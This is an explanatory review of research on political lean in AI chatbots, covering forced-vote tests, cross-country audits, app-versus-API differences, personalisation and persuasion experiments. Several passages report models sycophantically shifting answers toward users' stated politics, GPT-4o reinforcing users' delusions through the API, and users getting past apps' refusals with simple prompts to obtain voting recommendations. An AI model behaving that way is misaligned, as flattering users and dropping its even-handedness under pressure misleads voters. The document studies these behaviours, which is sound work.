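A forced choice shows which way a model leans and how consistently, but not how strongly. A model that scores every Democrat at 51 out of 100 and every Republican at 49 will pick the Democrat every time, just as a strong partisan would. A percentage near 100 can therefore reflect a very small preference, which is the main reason Convovo's figures look so much more extreme than the ratings by the public. The models' preferences did hold across the country, even in districts that heavily favored the other party. GPT chose the Democrat in 57 of 67 races in heavily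 Republican districts, and Grok chose the Republican in 47 of 72 races in heavily Democratic ones.

OpenAI objected that Convovo had used the API, which lets programmers connect the model to their own software, with a prompt that explicitly demanded a recommendation. "The API doesn't reflect the experience people have when they ask ChatGPT questions," a spokesperson said. This is correct for default answers. The consumer apps for both models refused to answer Convovo's question, and the Algorithms+Elections Project found an outright endorsement in only 2 of 576 voting-advice answers from ChatGPT. But the objection doesn't rule out a lean, because Parikh later got past the apps' refusals with simple prompts, and the recommendations largely matched his earlier results.

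Both models could search the web, and Convovo also looked into where their choices came from. A Christian conservative voter guide appeared in 39% of Grok's answers, and the site of Turning Point Action, a conservative campaign group, appeared in 23%. GPT relied heavily on Wikipedia, the Associated Press, Axios and Reddit. At TechCrunch's request, Parikh reran 30 races with search turned off. GPT still chose the Democrat in 24 of them. Grok refused to choose in 27 and chose the Democrat in the other three. Parikh concluded that GPT's preference is built into the model, whereas Grok's comes from what it searches for.

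His conclusion about GPT is well supported. The one about Grok needs more care, because the version of the no-search test that made Grok refuse also listed the candidates' names and parties. Either the lack of search or the added details could have prompted the refusals. 林 reports that, in the full set of 479 races, Grok refused all three times in 441 under those conditions. Every request to Grok also carried about 1,240 tokens (fragments of words) of extra text that Convovo had not written and could not read. Grok also does not always favour conservative sources. *Inside AI's election news diet* (Miyazaki and Thompson, 2026) traced the sources five models used for the year's Senate races and found that Grok drew heavily on the New York Times.

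### Is the lean the same in other countries?

A model that sits left of centre in the United States may be near the middle elsewhere. In *Issue Bias in Generative AI Writing Assistance*, Bruinsma, Fredén and colleagues (2026) tested this before Sweden's September election. They combined 107 policy proposals with 77 writing tasks, such as speeches and opinion pieces, and collected 148,302 responses from six models. They scored each model's support for each proposal from −2 to +2 and compared it with the positions of Sweden's eight parliamentary parties.

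All six models were closest to the centre-left Social Democrats, although Grok was practically as close to the centre-right Moderates. But after the researchers corrected for the number of comparisons, no model was significantly closer to one party than to another. They note that in a similar American study every model was closer to the Democrats than to the Republicans, and suggest that the difference reflects Sweden's more left-leaning politics.

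That may be so, but the design would have blurred any lean. Even the prompts the researchers call neutral could invite agreement, since one example is a request for an essay on why Sweden should adopt the euro. Under these prompts, no model mostly opposed any of the 107 proposals. Apart from Grok, the models averaged +0.83 on introducing a third legal gender and +0.79 on repealing the country's Gender Recognition Act, two proposals that pull in opposite directions. They were evidently following the task's wording to a large extent. The Swedish result is therefore only weak evidence that the models are neutral there.

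Comparisons between models are more reliable, because all six received the same prompts. Claude, DeepSeek, Gemini and Mistral had very similar profiles. ChatGPT gave mostly balanced text on 77 of the 107 proposals. Grok differed from the others on migration, crime and gender. It scored +1.22 on making health and education staff report undocumented migrants, while the others averaged −0.03. It scored −0.46 on the third legal gender.

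In Denmark, a team led by Stephanie Brandl gave popular models a quiz that Danish voters use to compare themselves with candidates. The models' answers put them at or left of the centre, according to the University of Copenhagen's *Researchers*, and Brandl says colleagues have found the same in Germany, Norway and the Netherlands. Her team also asked chatbots to recommend parties to invented voters, and the quiz scores would not have predicted the results. The chatbots recommended three parties far too often: the Red–Green Alliance on the far left, the Moderates in the centre and the Liberal Alliance on the right. Some models never put Venstre, a large and long-established centre-right party, first.

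The results from Japan differ even more from the American ones. *Why Do AI Models Tell Left-Wing Voters to Support the Communist Party?* (Miyazaki and Hall, 2026) tested five models on 36,300 profiles of invented voters during Japan's 2026 general election. When a profile included no policy views, three of the models recommended the conservative Liberal Democratic Party in 41% to 50% of cases, and the other two refused more than half the time. When a profile included left-wing views, all five converged on the Communist Party, even though other parties held the same positions on the relevant issues. Opposition to amending the constitution raised the chance of a Communist recommendation by 37 to 98 percentage points, depending on the model.

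Miyazaki and Hall attribute the result to which websites the models can read. The Communist Party keeps its site and newspaper open to everyone, while major Japanese news outlets block AI companies' software from reading theirs. The party's site was among those the models cited most. The explanation is plausible, and it accounts for the same odd result in products from three rival companies. It also means that a country's chatbots can acquire a slant without anyone at an AI company adding it.

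### Where the lean comes from

American models lean left even with search turned off, which open websites can't explain. Brookings points to training data, and says the largest share comes from Reddit, whose users lean left, and Wikipedia. Rival companies train on much the same text, which would explain why their models resemble one another. The Decoder suggests that Grok scored further left than its owner would like because xAI trained it on the same data its competitors used, or on their chatbots' output.

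Post-training can add to the lean. The people who score answers bring their own politics, and Brookings recommends recruiting them from more varied backgrounds. Suyash Fulay of MIT and colleagues trained reward models, the programs that score answers during post-training, to give true statements higher scores than false ones. The reward models came to give left-leaning statements higher scores as well. Communications of the ACM raises the possibility that language models already associate truth with certain political views, and that training on fairly impartial data strengthens the association.

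The LessWrong critique adds several more guesses. Companies sell one model worldwide, and public health insurance is uncontroversial in most rich countries. Companies also train models to respect expert consensus, which is closer to the Democrats' position on climate change and vaccines. The last guess, which is untested, is that companies train hard against bigotry, and models learn to avoid ordinary conservative positions too because they often appear alongside bigotry online.

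Developers can also shift a model's political lean on purpose. In July 2025, Grok's answer to a user identified misinformation as the biggest threat to Western civilisation. Musk called the answer idiotic and promised a fix, and the next day's version named low birth rates instead. The New York Times found that Grok's answers moved right on more than half of its test questions between May and July. But the public still rated Grok as the most left-leaning major model late that summer, so changing some answers had not changed its overall lean.

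### How far "one ideology" is accurate

Grok is the strongest evidence against the claim that all chatbots share one political lean, and its results vary more than any other model's.

| Test | Version | Result for Grok |
|---|---|---|
| Public ratings, late summer 2025 | Current at the time | Furthest left of the major models |
| Quizzes, late 2025 | Current at the time | Right of its earlier score on one, "establishment liberal" on the other |
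| Role-play, 2026 | 4.1 | Slightly right, but not distinguishable from zero |
| Thirty-word answers, June 2026 | 4.3 | Left-only in 40%, with more right-only replies than any rival |
| Swedish writing tasks, summer 2026 | 4.3 | Conservative on migration, crime and gender |
| Forced votes with web search, October 2026 | 4.7 | Republican in 92% of its choices |

The later results are mostly further right, which suggests that xAI has gradually moved the model to the right. But no two rows use the same test, so part of the apparent shift may come from differences between the tests.

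In American tests, the other models leaned the same way, but to very different degrees. Gemini was close to neutral in both the public ratings and the Post's test, and Claude was largely even-handed when it could answer at length. The models' positions were also not consistent enough to call an ideology. In Khetan and Khetan's role-play scenarios, every model supported letting speakers with extreme views give a talk, and none supported teaching gender theory in elementary schools. On a $25 minimum wage, GPT was in favour, Claude was against, and several others gave qualified answers.

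Because ChatGPT is the most popular chatbot, what Americans encounter depends more on it than on the average of all these models. OpenAI's models lean left most consistently in the American tests. Their lean is moderate in ordinary answers and looks extreme only when a researcher limits the model to 30 words or demands a vote. Grok's Republican choices don't offset this lean, since more than five times as many people use ChatGPT as use Grok.

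## Does the lean found in tests reach ordinary users?

Researchers usually measure political lean by sending questions to a model through the API that programmers use. Most people instead use an app or website, where the company adds its own instructions and the chatbot may search the web or draw on earlier conversations. Users also word their questions differently from those in a political quiz. Any of these differences could weaken a lean, strengthen it, or make it vary in direction from user to user.

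### Why the app and the API can disagree

A chatbot app begins each conversation with a system prompt, a set of hidden company instructions that may include how to handle politics. Other software may block a request before it reaches the model or change the reply afterwards. Answers from a model tested without these additions may therefore differ from what app users see, and companies often say so when a test embarrasses them. When Proof News' *Seeking Reliable Election Information?* reported on Llama 2's election answers, Meta replied that Llama 2 was for developers, and that the Meta AI product mostly sent people to state election authorities.

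Kirgis, Hawriluk and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Spirals of Delusion*, compared how two ChatGPT models behave through the API and on the ChatGPT website. They ran 56 conversations of 20 turns each, half through the API and half on the website. Another AI model played a user with delusions or conspiracy theories, and research assistants graded every reply for behaviour such as flattery, pushback and support for false beliefs. GPT-4o's bad behaviour was nearly twice as intense through the API as on the website, and on the website it suggested outside help 40 times as often. The difference was smaller for GPT-5, which behaved slightly worse on the website.

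Results also went out of date quickly. In August 2025, the API version of GPT-5 showed roughly ten times as much bad behaviour as good. By October, the ratio had roughly reversed under the same model name.

These figures are rough because there were only 14 conversations for each combination of model and interface, and none of them tested political lean. In *API Benchmark Scores Do Not Reliably Transfer to Chatbot Interfaces*, Wang, Baumann and colleagues (2026) ran a larger comparison of ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini on nine standard tests. Scores averaged 3.4 percentage points higher through the API than in the apps. The largest gap was on a test of sycophancy, in which a model reads a personal dispute and then a version with the moral roles reversed. The share of disputes in which Claude Haiku 4.5 sided with the writer both times was 28 percentage points higher in the app than through the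 API.

Wang and colleagues had switched off memory and web search, or told the model not to search, so neither can explain much of the gap. Adding copies of the companies' system prompts to the API requests reduced the average difference only slightly, from 6.5 points to 6.4. (This average counts gaps in either direction, which is why it exceeds 3.4.) The copies may have been out of date, and the companies may run slightly different models in their apps.

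These results give no reason to think that apps lean less than APIs. They also show that the gap between the two varies in size and direction from model to model, so no fixed correction can convert an API score into an app score.

The wording of a question can matter as much as the interface. GPT-5.5 gave far fewer one-sided replies without the Washington Post's added instructions. Users can also get past an app's caution by persisting. According to Bot Mutiny's *AI Chatbots Gave Wrong Voting Info and Candidate Lists Before Midterms* (2026), NPR pushed five chatbots to say whom to vote for, and four gave lists of candidates.

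### What a stated party does to the answers

Even through the API, a model's lean depends on what it is told about the person asking. *Political Bias Audits of LLMs Capture Sycophancy to the Inferred Auditor* (Törnberg and Schimmel, 2026) tested six models, including GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, on the Political Compass Test, Pew's political quiz and 1,540 questions from Pew's opinion surveys. For each survey question, the researchers calculated whether the model's answer was closer to those of Democratic or Republican respondents.

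When given no information about the asker, all six models leaned left on all three instruments. Törnberg and Schimmel then took the 500 survey questions that most divided the parties and began each with either "As a conservative Republican, I want your view on the following question" or the same sentence with "progressive Democrat".

| What the model knew about the asker | Share of the 500 questions on which its answer was closer to Democrats' |
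|---|---|
| Nothing | 70–77% |
| Progressive Democrat | 85–93% |
| Conservative Republican | 14–43% |

The ranges cover the six models. All six moved to the Republican side of the midpoint when the asker was a conservative Republican, and five also crossed the centre of the Political Compass.

The conservative sentence had eight times the effect of the progressive one, measured by the average change in distance from the two parties' answers. Much of that imbalance is a ceiling effect. A model whose answers already match Democrats' on 70% of questions can rise by 30 points at most, and the progressive sentence produced a rise of 10 to 17. The eightfold figure therefore doesn't show that models are eight times as sycophantic toward conservatives.

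The conservative sentence is also ambiguous, because a model could take it as a description of the user or as a request to answer the way a conservative Republican would. Törnberg and Schimmel accept that some of the shift probably comes from models following an implied instruction. They argue that flattery of the user explains more of it, because the models that leaned furthest left at the start also shifted the most to the right. But models playing a Republican would end up in much the same place wherever they started, so those that started furthest left would also shift the most.

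### Are audits measuring the auditor?

Törnberg and Schimmel argue more broadly that the default lean is itself partly sycophancy. A multiple-choice question about gun laws looks like research, so a model may infer that an academic is asking and give the answer it predicts an academic would want.

Two tests provide some direct evidence for this. When the models were asked to describe the likely asker, 94% of their replies named a researcher, a pollster or an academic. The models also guessed which answer the asker wanted to hear on the 30 most partisan questions. With no information about the asker, they picked the Democratic answer 75% of the time, compared with 87% when the asker was described as a progressive Democrat and 19% when described as a conservative Republican.

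The guesses are weaker evidence than they seem, because a model's lean might cause its guess about the asker rather than the reverse. A model that rates the Democratic answer as correct might also predict that most people want to hear it.

A side experiment in the same paper better tests whether models lean left because they tailor their answers to suit an academic. If they do, the lean should shrink when someone else is asking. Törnberg and Schimmel tried an "ordinary American answering a survey", a retiree filling in a survey sent by post, and a student doing civics homework. The first two moved the answers slightly to the right, by about 7% as much as the conservative Republican did, and the student made almost no difference. So either the models tailor their answers to Democratic preferences for nearly everyone, or they lean left for reasons unrelated to the asker.

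Someone who opens a new account and asks about gun laws, revealing nothing about themselves, gets the default answer whether it comes from the model's training data or from a wrong guess about who is asking. Törnberg and Schimmel call the default lean real, but their result undermines the assumption that a single score describes what every user will see.

### When the user's politics emerge in conversation

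People more often mention an opinion in passing than announce their party before asking a question. Timoneda (2026), in *Auditing Political Alignment in LLM Assistants*, designed 7,500 conversations to work this way. Timoneda preregistered the study, publishing its design before collecting the data.

In each conversation about abortion, a scripted user chatted for seven turns and revealed a view somewhere between strongly conservative and strongly liberal. The user then asked "So should abortion be legal?" and pressed twice for a direct answer. Two models scored the answers from 0 (illegal in all cases) to 10 (legal in all cases). They counted a reply as a refusal if the chatbot gave no view of its own, so what Timoneda calls refusals include fair descriptions of both sides, which many people would call balanced answers.

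| Model | Refusals | Average scores of the other answers, from the least to the most favourable group of users |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 7% | 4.82 to 8.40 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 76% | 0.09 to 8.21 |
| Mistral Small 3.2 | 78% | 6.65 to 8.35 |
| Grok 4.3 | 85% | 0.07 to 4.05 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 92% | Moderate, from only 65 answers |
| Gemma 4 | 100% | None |

GPT-5.5 leaned left but also adapted its answers to the user. It told a strongly liberal user that abortion should be legal in nearly all cases, but offered a strongly conservative one a compromise near the middle of the scale. Its answers to users who had revealed nothing averaged 6.79. Its answers ranged mostly from the centre to the left, while Grok's ranged from the centre to the far right.

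Claude also gave strongly conservative users a view more often, in 35% of its answers to them compared with about 3% of its answers to everyone else. Some of these views were liberal and others were conservative, so Claude was not consistently agreeing with those users.

DeepSeek and Mistral refused about three-quarters of the direct questions, but they had already revealed views by agreeing with the user during the small talk. DeepSeek's replies to the user's last stated opinion averaged 2.92 for strong conservatives and 6.91 for strong liberals. A test that recorded only the final answers would have missed this agreement.

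The models adapted to the user much less on settled questions. GPT, Claude, DeepSeek and Mistral gave climate sceptics and believers almost identical answers, close to the scientific consensus. Grok's agreement with the consensus fell from 9.64 out of 10 when it knew nothing about the user to 6.78 with strong sceptics. Gemma refused to answer sceptics about half the time, but kept to the consensus when it did answer. All six models condemned Nazism, even when the user sympathised with it. But every model moved towards the user's taste on whether pineapple belongs on pizza. Since all six can adapt on such a trivial question, Timoneda concludes that companies choose where to limit adaptation.

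These choices can also change unnoticed. In February 2026, Timoneda ran the same abortion script on Grok 3, whose answers to strongly liberal users averaged 9.2. By July, Grok 4.3's answers to them ranged from 3.9 to 4.7, but it still moved towards conservatives. If refusals count as 5, the two versions average 5.10 and 4.72, and the change almost disappears.

Like most others here, the study is weaker evidence about ordinary use because Timoneda reached the models through APIs or ran them on local computers, without the apps' memory or system prompts. For Google, Timoneda tested the downloadable Gemma model rather than the Gemini app. The scripted users also revealed strong opinions and kept demanding replies, so the results show how models can respond to behavior that is probably uncommon.

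### What ChatGPT told 160 voters

The Algorithms+Elections Project avoided these problems by testing ChatGPT in people's own accounts. During the last four days before the November 2026 midterms, it recruited 160 users in Texas, Ohio, Michigan, Iowa and Maine, which all had competitive Senate races. The participants told the researchers their politics, but the researchers never passed this on to ChatGPT. Participants then installed a browser extension that sent the questions and recorded the answers.

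The questions, such as "How have the tariffs affected the country?", covered the candidates' positions, the administration's record, local election news and voting advice. ChatGPT answered every question four times for each user, twice with its memory of past conversations on and twice with it off. Two models, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and GPT-6.1, rated the four answers from −3 (favours the Democratic side) to +3 (favours the Republican side), with no indication of which ones had used memory.

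The repeats were necessary because ChatGPT words its answer differently every time. Suppose an answer with memory and one without differ by an average of 0.6 points, but two answers in the same setting already differ by 0.5. Memory then accounts for only 0.1. The researchers made this subtraction and found an effect of 0.12 standard deviations, or about 0.1 points on the seven-point scale. (A standard deviation measures how widely the ratings typically vary.)

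That figure shows how much memory changed the slant, but not in which direction. In a separate calculation, the project found that memory made answers slightly more Democratic for Democrats and slightly more Republican for Republicans. The shift was 0.10 standard deviations, or about 0.08 points, which is equivalent to one answer in twelve moving by a single point and the rest not changing.

Some people's answers changed by more than this small average. A Republican in Ohio who cared most about prescription drug costs asked whom to vote for. The answer scored −1.5 with memory off and 0 with it on. A Democrat in Michigan who cared most about protecting democracy got a neutral answer with memory off. With memory on, ChatGPT recommended the Democratic candidate, and the answer scored −3.

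Such recommendations were extremely rare. Only two of the 576 voting-advice answers contained one, both with memory on. The slant came mainly from what the answers emphasised, while their sources and tone hardly differed. Memory most affected answers to questions about news.

The project's analysis is preliminary, and the numbers may change. The shift towards the user's side was statistically significant (p < 0.05), but 160 people is a small sample for such a small effect. The design may also understate personalisation. ChatGPT can often see a user's name and approximate location even with memory off, so the comparison answers were not fully anonymous. Because the extension sent prepared questions, the audit could not measure how ChatGPT adapts when a user volunteers an opinion in the same conversation, which Timoneda tested.

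That difference probably explains much of the contrast with the API studies. Törnberg and Schimmel's models were given a party label directly above the question and had to pick an option. ChatGPT had only the political cues in old conversations, many of which may have contained none, and it could write several paragraphs. Researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology who are also studying how election answers vary by user told Hsu in *Voters Are Asking A.I. About Elections. The Answers Can Vary by User* that it was too early to draw definite conclusions about systematic bias.

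### Slant from the sources a chatbot finds

Web search can introduce a slant that comes from neither the model nor the user. NewsGuard, a company that rates news sources, tested seven chatbots on election questions involving twelve partisan websites that resemble local newspapers, six from each side of politics. According to Novaknown's *Election Chatbots Cited Partisan News Sites* (2026), 48.2% of the 168 answers cited at least one of these sites, and only one answer identified a site as partisan. ChatGPT cited them most often, in 70.8% of its answers, and Grok least often, in 29.2%.

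Left-leaning sites appeared in 36.3% of the answers and right-leaning ones in 11.9%. These shares add up to 48.2%, so almost no answer cited partisan sites from both sides. NewsGuard noted that the progressive networks published much more during the period, which could explain the imbalance even if the chatbots don't favor left-leaning sites.

NewsGuard's analysts wrote that voters were getting "partisan talking points in the guise of neutral news summaries" (quoted in Slashdot's *Are AI Chatbots Spreading Misinformation to US Voters?*, 2026). The audit supports only part of this, because it counted citations, and a chatbot can cite a partisan site for a plain fact such as a candidate's vote on a bill. NewsGuard chose questions that involved these sites, so the 48.2% doesn't apply to election questions in general. NewsGuard also has a commercial interest in the result, since it sells a $4.95-a-month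 browser extension that displays its ratings inside ChatGPT and Gemini.

Journalists independently found similar problems. Huo (2026) reported for NPR in *Websites pretending to be local news are boosting Democratic candidates* that ChatGPT picked up such sites while Google's products avoided promoting them. Bot Mutiny's *ChatGPT Cited Sites Posing as Local News That Promote Democratic House Candidates* (2026) gives an example. When asked which candidates in a Michigan district cared about affordability, ChatGPT put the Democrat Sean McCann first and cited the Kalamazoo Beacon, whose 16 stories were all about McCann.

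Search can also favour the right. The Washington Post found that ChatGPT cited the Ballot Brief, an AI-written election guide, in 22% of its election answers, and Copilot in 75%. Werdmuller (2026), in *Chatbot election answers are dominated by one right-wing dude*, points out that one man controls the site. As with the Communist Party's open website in Japan, search can favour whoever publishes the most material that chatbots can easily find.

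### One outlook or many?

Tailoring does not cancel a shared left lean, even when conservatives and progressives get very different answers. Suppose 30% of users reveal that they are conservative, 30% that they are progressive, and 40% reveal nothing. If each group got answers in the middle of Törnberg and Schimmel's range for that group, the answers overall would be closer to Democrats' on about 65% of partisan questions. If half of users revealed that they were conservative and the other half that they were progressive, the figure would still be about 59%.

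ChatGPT's memory produces far less separation than that. A shift of 0.08 points barely changes the default answer, so most people who ask ChatGPT an ordinary political question get roughly the same outlook.

The choice of chatbot can make a larger difference. Alaska News' *AI chatbots are weighing in on Senate races from Alaska to Maine* (2026) followed ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok through six Senate races for two months. The four agreed about health care but differed on prices, and Grok leaned Republican. Timoneda's results on abortion show a similar split. A strongly liberal user got a firmly liberal answer from GPT-5.5 and both sides from Gemma. When Grok took a position at all, it gave that user a view slightly to the right of the middle.

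Users therefore encounter a few company defaults, most of them left of centre, rather than views tailored to each person. A Democrat and a Republican who ask ChatGPT about tariffs will usually read answers with nearly the same slant. The main exception is when someone volunteers a strong opinion and then asks the chatbot for its own.

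## Can a chatbot's slant change opinions when it is not trying to persuade?

Many experiments measure people's political opinions after they talk to a chatbot, but few test chatbots as people ordinarily use them. In most, researchers instruct the model to persuade the participant. In some, they give it a liberal or conservative bias without asking it to persuade anyone. The worry about chatbots sharing a political lean concerns ordinary use, where nobody has told the model which side to take and the user just wants an answer. The effects there are much smaller. Deliberate persuasion can move opinions by about ten points on a 100-point scale. Ordinary answers have moved them by at most two or three points on average, and by no detectable amount in the most direct test.

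### Models told to persuade

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) provides the largest body of evidence on deliberate persuasion. Its experiments covered 76,977 British adults, 19 models and 707 political issues, and the researchers told each model which side to argue. A March 2025 version of GPT-4o moved opinion by nearly 12 points out of 100, and Grok 3 by about 9, compared with people who had no persuasive conversation. Supplying facts was the most effective method, and models told to supply information were 27% more persuasive than models told only to be as persuasive as they could. However, the methods that made models more persuasive also made their claims less accurate.

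Opinions of well-known candidates are harder to move. In *Persuading voters using human-artificial intelligence dialogues*, Lin, Czarnek and colleagues (2025) had models argue for a leading candidate in American, Canadian and Polish elections. Science News' *Chatbots spewing facts, and falsehoods, can sway voters* reports that in the American study, Kamala Harris supporters moved almost four points towards Trump on a 100-point scale after about six minutes with a pro-Trump chatbot, while Trump supporters moved about 2.3 points towards Harris after talking to a pro-Harris chatbot. On a Massachusetts ballot measure, by contrast, the shifts reached double digits.

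These results show what a campaign or a government could do with a chatbot built to persuade, and the technology has kept improving. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026) gives its main finding in its title. But the results are poor estimates of how much chatbots influence people in everyday use. A model instructed to persuade selects only facts that support one side, whereas an ordinary chatbot often presents both sides. Nature Asia also points out that the participants in Lin and colleagues' experiments knew the AI would try to persuade them. This could have made them more guarded or more attentive than ordinary users.

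### Models told to hold a bias

Fisher, Feng and colleagues (2024), in *Biased LLMs can Influence Political Decision-Making*, tested something closer to ordinary use. They secretly gave GPT-3.5, now a very old model, a liberal bias, a conservative bias or neither. Then 299 Americans, half of them Democrats and half Republicans, used it for two tasks. In one, they learned about obscure subjects, such as covenant marriage and an American wildlife law from 1900, and gave their opinions before and after. In the other, they played a mayor dividing spare money between education, welfare, public safety and veterans' services, and the model commented on their plans.

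The biased models influenced even people from the opposite party. Democrats who consulted the conservative model cut education's share of the budget by 5.7 percentage points and raised the share for veterans by 5.5. Republicans who consulted the liberal model cut public safety's share by 6.6 points and raised education's by 5.0. Just over half of the people who used a biased model noticed the bias, but their budgets shifted about as much as those of people who didn't.

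On the obscure subjects, both biased models moved Democrats on causes that conservatives usually support, and the liberal model moved Republicans on them too. On causes that liberals usually support, the liberal model had no more effect than the neutral one, because the neutral one had already moved both parties to the left. That shift could reflect GPT-3.5's own political lean, or it could come from simply learning about a subject such as multifamily housing. The experiment can't distinguish between these explanations because it had no group that learned about the subjects without a chatbot.

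The biases were much stronger than a typical default lean. The neutral version refused to take a position on 76% of the statements in the Political Compass Test, while the conservative version refused on 6% and the liberal version on none. The researchers also told the biased models which side to favour on each subject. The experiment is good evidence that people do not automatically resist a chatbot that favours the other political side, but it provides little evidence about how far a mild lean would move them.

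### Slanted help with writing

People can also absorb a slant while using AI to write. In *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views*, Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues (2023) asked 1,506 people to write a post about whether social media is good for society. Some had an assistant that suggested text for one side of the argument. Waldron (2023), in *Writing with AI help can shift your opinions*, reports that they were twice as likely as people without an assistant to write a paragraph agreeing with that side, and more likely to report the same opinion in a later survey.

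*Biased AI writing assistants shift users' attitudes on societal issues* (2026), published in Science Advances, describes two further experiments with 2,582 people in total. Participants' attitudes on topics including the death penalty, standardised testing and voting rights for felons again moved towards the assistant's position. The news aggregator Particle.news puts the shift at roughly half a point on a five-point scale, even among people who did not accept the suggested text. Most participants were unaware of the bias, according to an earlier version of the paper, *Bias in AI Autocomplete Suggestions Leads to Attitude Shift on Societal Issues*. Warnings did little to reduce the effect. In *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (2026), however, a warning did help people resist persuasive conversations.

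A suggestion that a writer rejects could still influence her by changing what she thinks about. *Reactive Writers* (2026) describes how people who write with AI stop searching their memories for ideas and instead judge and develop the ideas on the screen. Someone writing about the death penalty might have begun with a case she remembered from the news. If the assistant first offers a sentence about wrongful convictions, she has to decide what to do with that sentence instead.

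Writing with a chatbot is also closer to real political use than debating one. *Talking Politics with Artificial Intelligence* (2026) analysed real conversations and found that seeking information, writing and processing documents made up 89.5% of users' political messages. But the researchers in these writing experiments had set the assistants to favour one side. An ordinary assistant with a mild lean would suggest a mixture of arguments, so its effect would presumably be smaller.

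### Ordinary summaries of history

In *How latent and prompting biases in AI-generated historical narratives influence opinions*, Shu, Karell and colleagues (2026) compared ordinary chatbot answers with Wikipedia. The team, based mostly at Yale, recruited 1,912 people who resembled the American population. Each person read short accounts of the Seattle General Strike of 1919, in which 65,000 workers stopped work for several days, and the 1968 student protests that led universities to set up ethnic studies departments. Some read Wikipedia's accounts, and the others read summaries by GPT-4o, which the researchers had asked for a plain, liberal or conservative version. All the summaries were factually accurate and differed only in framing and emphasis.

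Participants then answered questions on related issues, such as when strikes are appropriate and whether schools should use the curriculum to advance social justice. The researchers scored the answers from 1 (extremely conservative) to 5 (extremely liberal).

| Account | Average opinion | Which readers differed from Wikipedia's readers |
|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia | 3.47 | – |
| GPT-4o, default | 3.57 | All readers taken together, but no ideological group on its own |
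| GPT-4o, liberal framing | 3.67 | Liberals, moderates and conservatives, by about 0.2 each |
| GPT-4o, conservative framing | 3.36 | All readers taken together, but only conservatives on their own, by 0.17 |

The default summaries therefore moved opinion by a tenth of a point, or 2.5% of the scale's width, although nobody designed them to change minds. This is about half the effect of the deliberately liberal summaries, and at the bottom of the range of 2.5 to 4 percentage points that *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI* gives for messages written to persuade.

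The overall finding is also fragile. Smaller groups give noisier estimates, so a real effect could easily fail to reach significance among liberals, moderates or conservatives separately. But a further statistical check by Shu and colleagues moderately supported the conclusion that the default summaries had no effect in any of the three groups. The overall effect is an average of the effects in the groups, so it can't be real if all three are zero.

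The comparison with Wikipedia also lacked a group that read nothing, so it can't show whether GPT-4o moved its readers left or Wikipedia moved its readers right. This hardly matters for someone who has replaced Wikipedia with ChatGPT, because the difference between the two is what has changed for her.

The researchers chose events that most people know little about. Karell told Dolan that they would probably have found no effect with the September 11 attacks or the January 6 riot, because people already hold firm views about them (*Relying on AI chatbots for historical facts can influence your political beliefs*, 2026). The result is therefore most relevant to subjects on which users have no opinion yet. Two events are a small sample, but GPT-4o also tended to put a liberal slant on similar events that the researchers did not show to participants, including anti-union protests.

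### Ordinary conversations about candidates and policies

In *Hidden Persuaders*, Potter, Lai and colleagues (2024) had 695 registered American voters discuss Joe Biden's and Donald Trump's policies with Claude 3 Opus, Llama 3 or GPT-4 Turbo. The researchers did not tell the models to persuade anyone, but all three models' responses favoured Biden. Each voter divided 100 points between the two candidates before and after five exchanges with the model.

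Biden's average share rose from 50.8 to 52.4. It stayed at 93.1, close to the maximum, among his own supporters, but rose from 8.1 to 10.6 among Trump's supporters and from 50 to 54.2 among voters who had started at exactly 50. Some Trump supporters moved the other way and complained about the models' politics.

The paper's best-known figure comes from the same conversations but is larger. Biden's lead among the participants grew from 0.7% to 4.6%. To calculate the lead, Potter and colleagues counted anyone above 50 points for a candidate as voting for that candidate. An undecided voter who moved from 50 to 51 therefore added a whole vote to Biden's total, and about a quarter of undecided voters moved towards him. The lead is a fair measure if these people vote the way they lean, but it makes a small change in feeling look like a large change in behaviour.

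Another 240 voters wrote down their thoughts on political topics without a chatbot. Compared with them, people who talked to the models gave Biden 1.5 to 2.3 more points, depending on the model. So the conversations probably had an effect, but the models' slant may not have caused it. Llama 3 favoured Biden most and moved Trump supporters least, by 0.8 points, while GPT-4 favoured Biden least and moved them by 3.3. Undecided voters shifted more when the replies were more favourable to Biden, but their own messages had helped to shape those replies. *What is the Causal Effect of a Conversation?* (2026) explains that randomly assigning people to a chatbot shows the effect of the assignment, but not the effect of what the chatbot then says.

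To isolate the effect of slant, researchers need ordinary models that lean in different directions. In *The Political Ideology of Large Language Models*, Aldahoul, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025) measured the positions of 43 models issue by issue, then used the most liberal and most conservative ones in an experiment with 1,523 Americans. On gun control, for example, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-4o were among the liberal models, and Grok 4.3 and Claude 4.6 Sonnet were among the conservative ones. Participants considered proposals on guns, immigration, policing and taxes. They said whether they supported each proposal, either after a three-minute chat with a model or without chatting first. The researchers told some models to argue their side and others only to stay on the topic and behave naturally.

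Models that argued a side shifted opinions 10.6 percentage points more than models that behaved naturally. The natural conversations had no detectable effect, with an estimated shift of 0.2 points away from the model's position. The margin of uncertainty extends up to about 1.4 points towards the model's position, converted at the rate implied by the paper's other results, so the experiment rules out a large everyday effect but not a small one.

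This is the best test so far of whether a default lean persuades, and it outweighs Potter and colleagues' result on that question because it used newer models, a larger sample and slants in both directions. It could still have missed an effect. A support-or-oppose question can't detect a shift from strong to weak support. Most people also already have views on guns and immigration, unlike the Seattle strike, and those views may be harder to change. The slant may also have barely appeared in the chats, because the researchers picked the models by their one-word answers to survey questions. When they put 883 real political questions to several models, judges rated between 64% and 81% of each model's answers as neutral.

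### Would people have changed their minds anyway?

People's opinions can change after a chat because they have learned something that they might also have learned elsewhere. *Conversational AI increases political knowledge as effectively as self-directed internet search* (Luettgau, Kirk and colleagues, 2025) reports the full results of the AI Security Institute's British experiments, which covered political views as well as knowledge. In the main comparison of chatbots with search engines (1,147 participants), people who had researched a topic agreed more with progressive statements about it and less with conservative ones. The gap in agreement between the two kinds of statement widened by about a third of a point on a seven-point scale, by the paper's scaling.

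The shift was almost the same with the chatbots as with search. Without the search group, the chatbots might have seemed responsible for a change that ordinary research also produces. But the estimate is again too uncertain to rule out a small effect. The chatbots could have added up to about a quarter of a point to the gap, which is as large relative to the scale as the effect of GPT-4o's default summaries.

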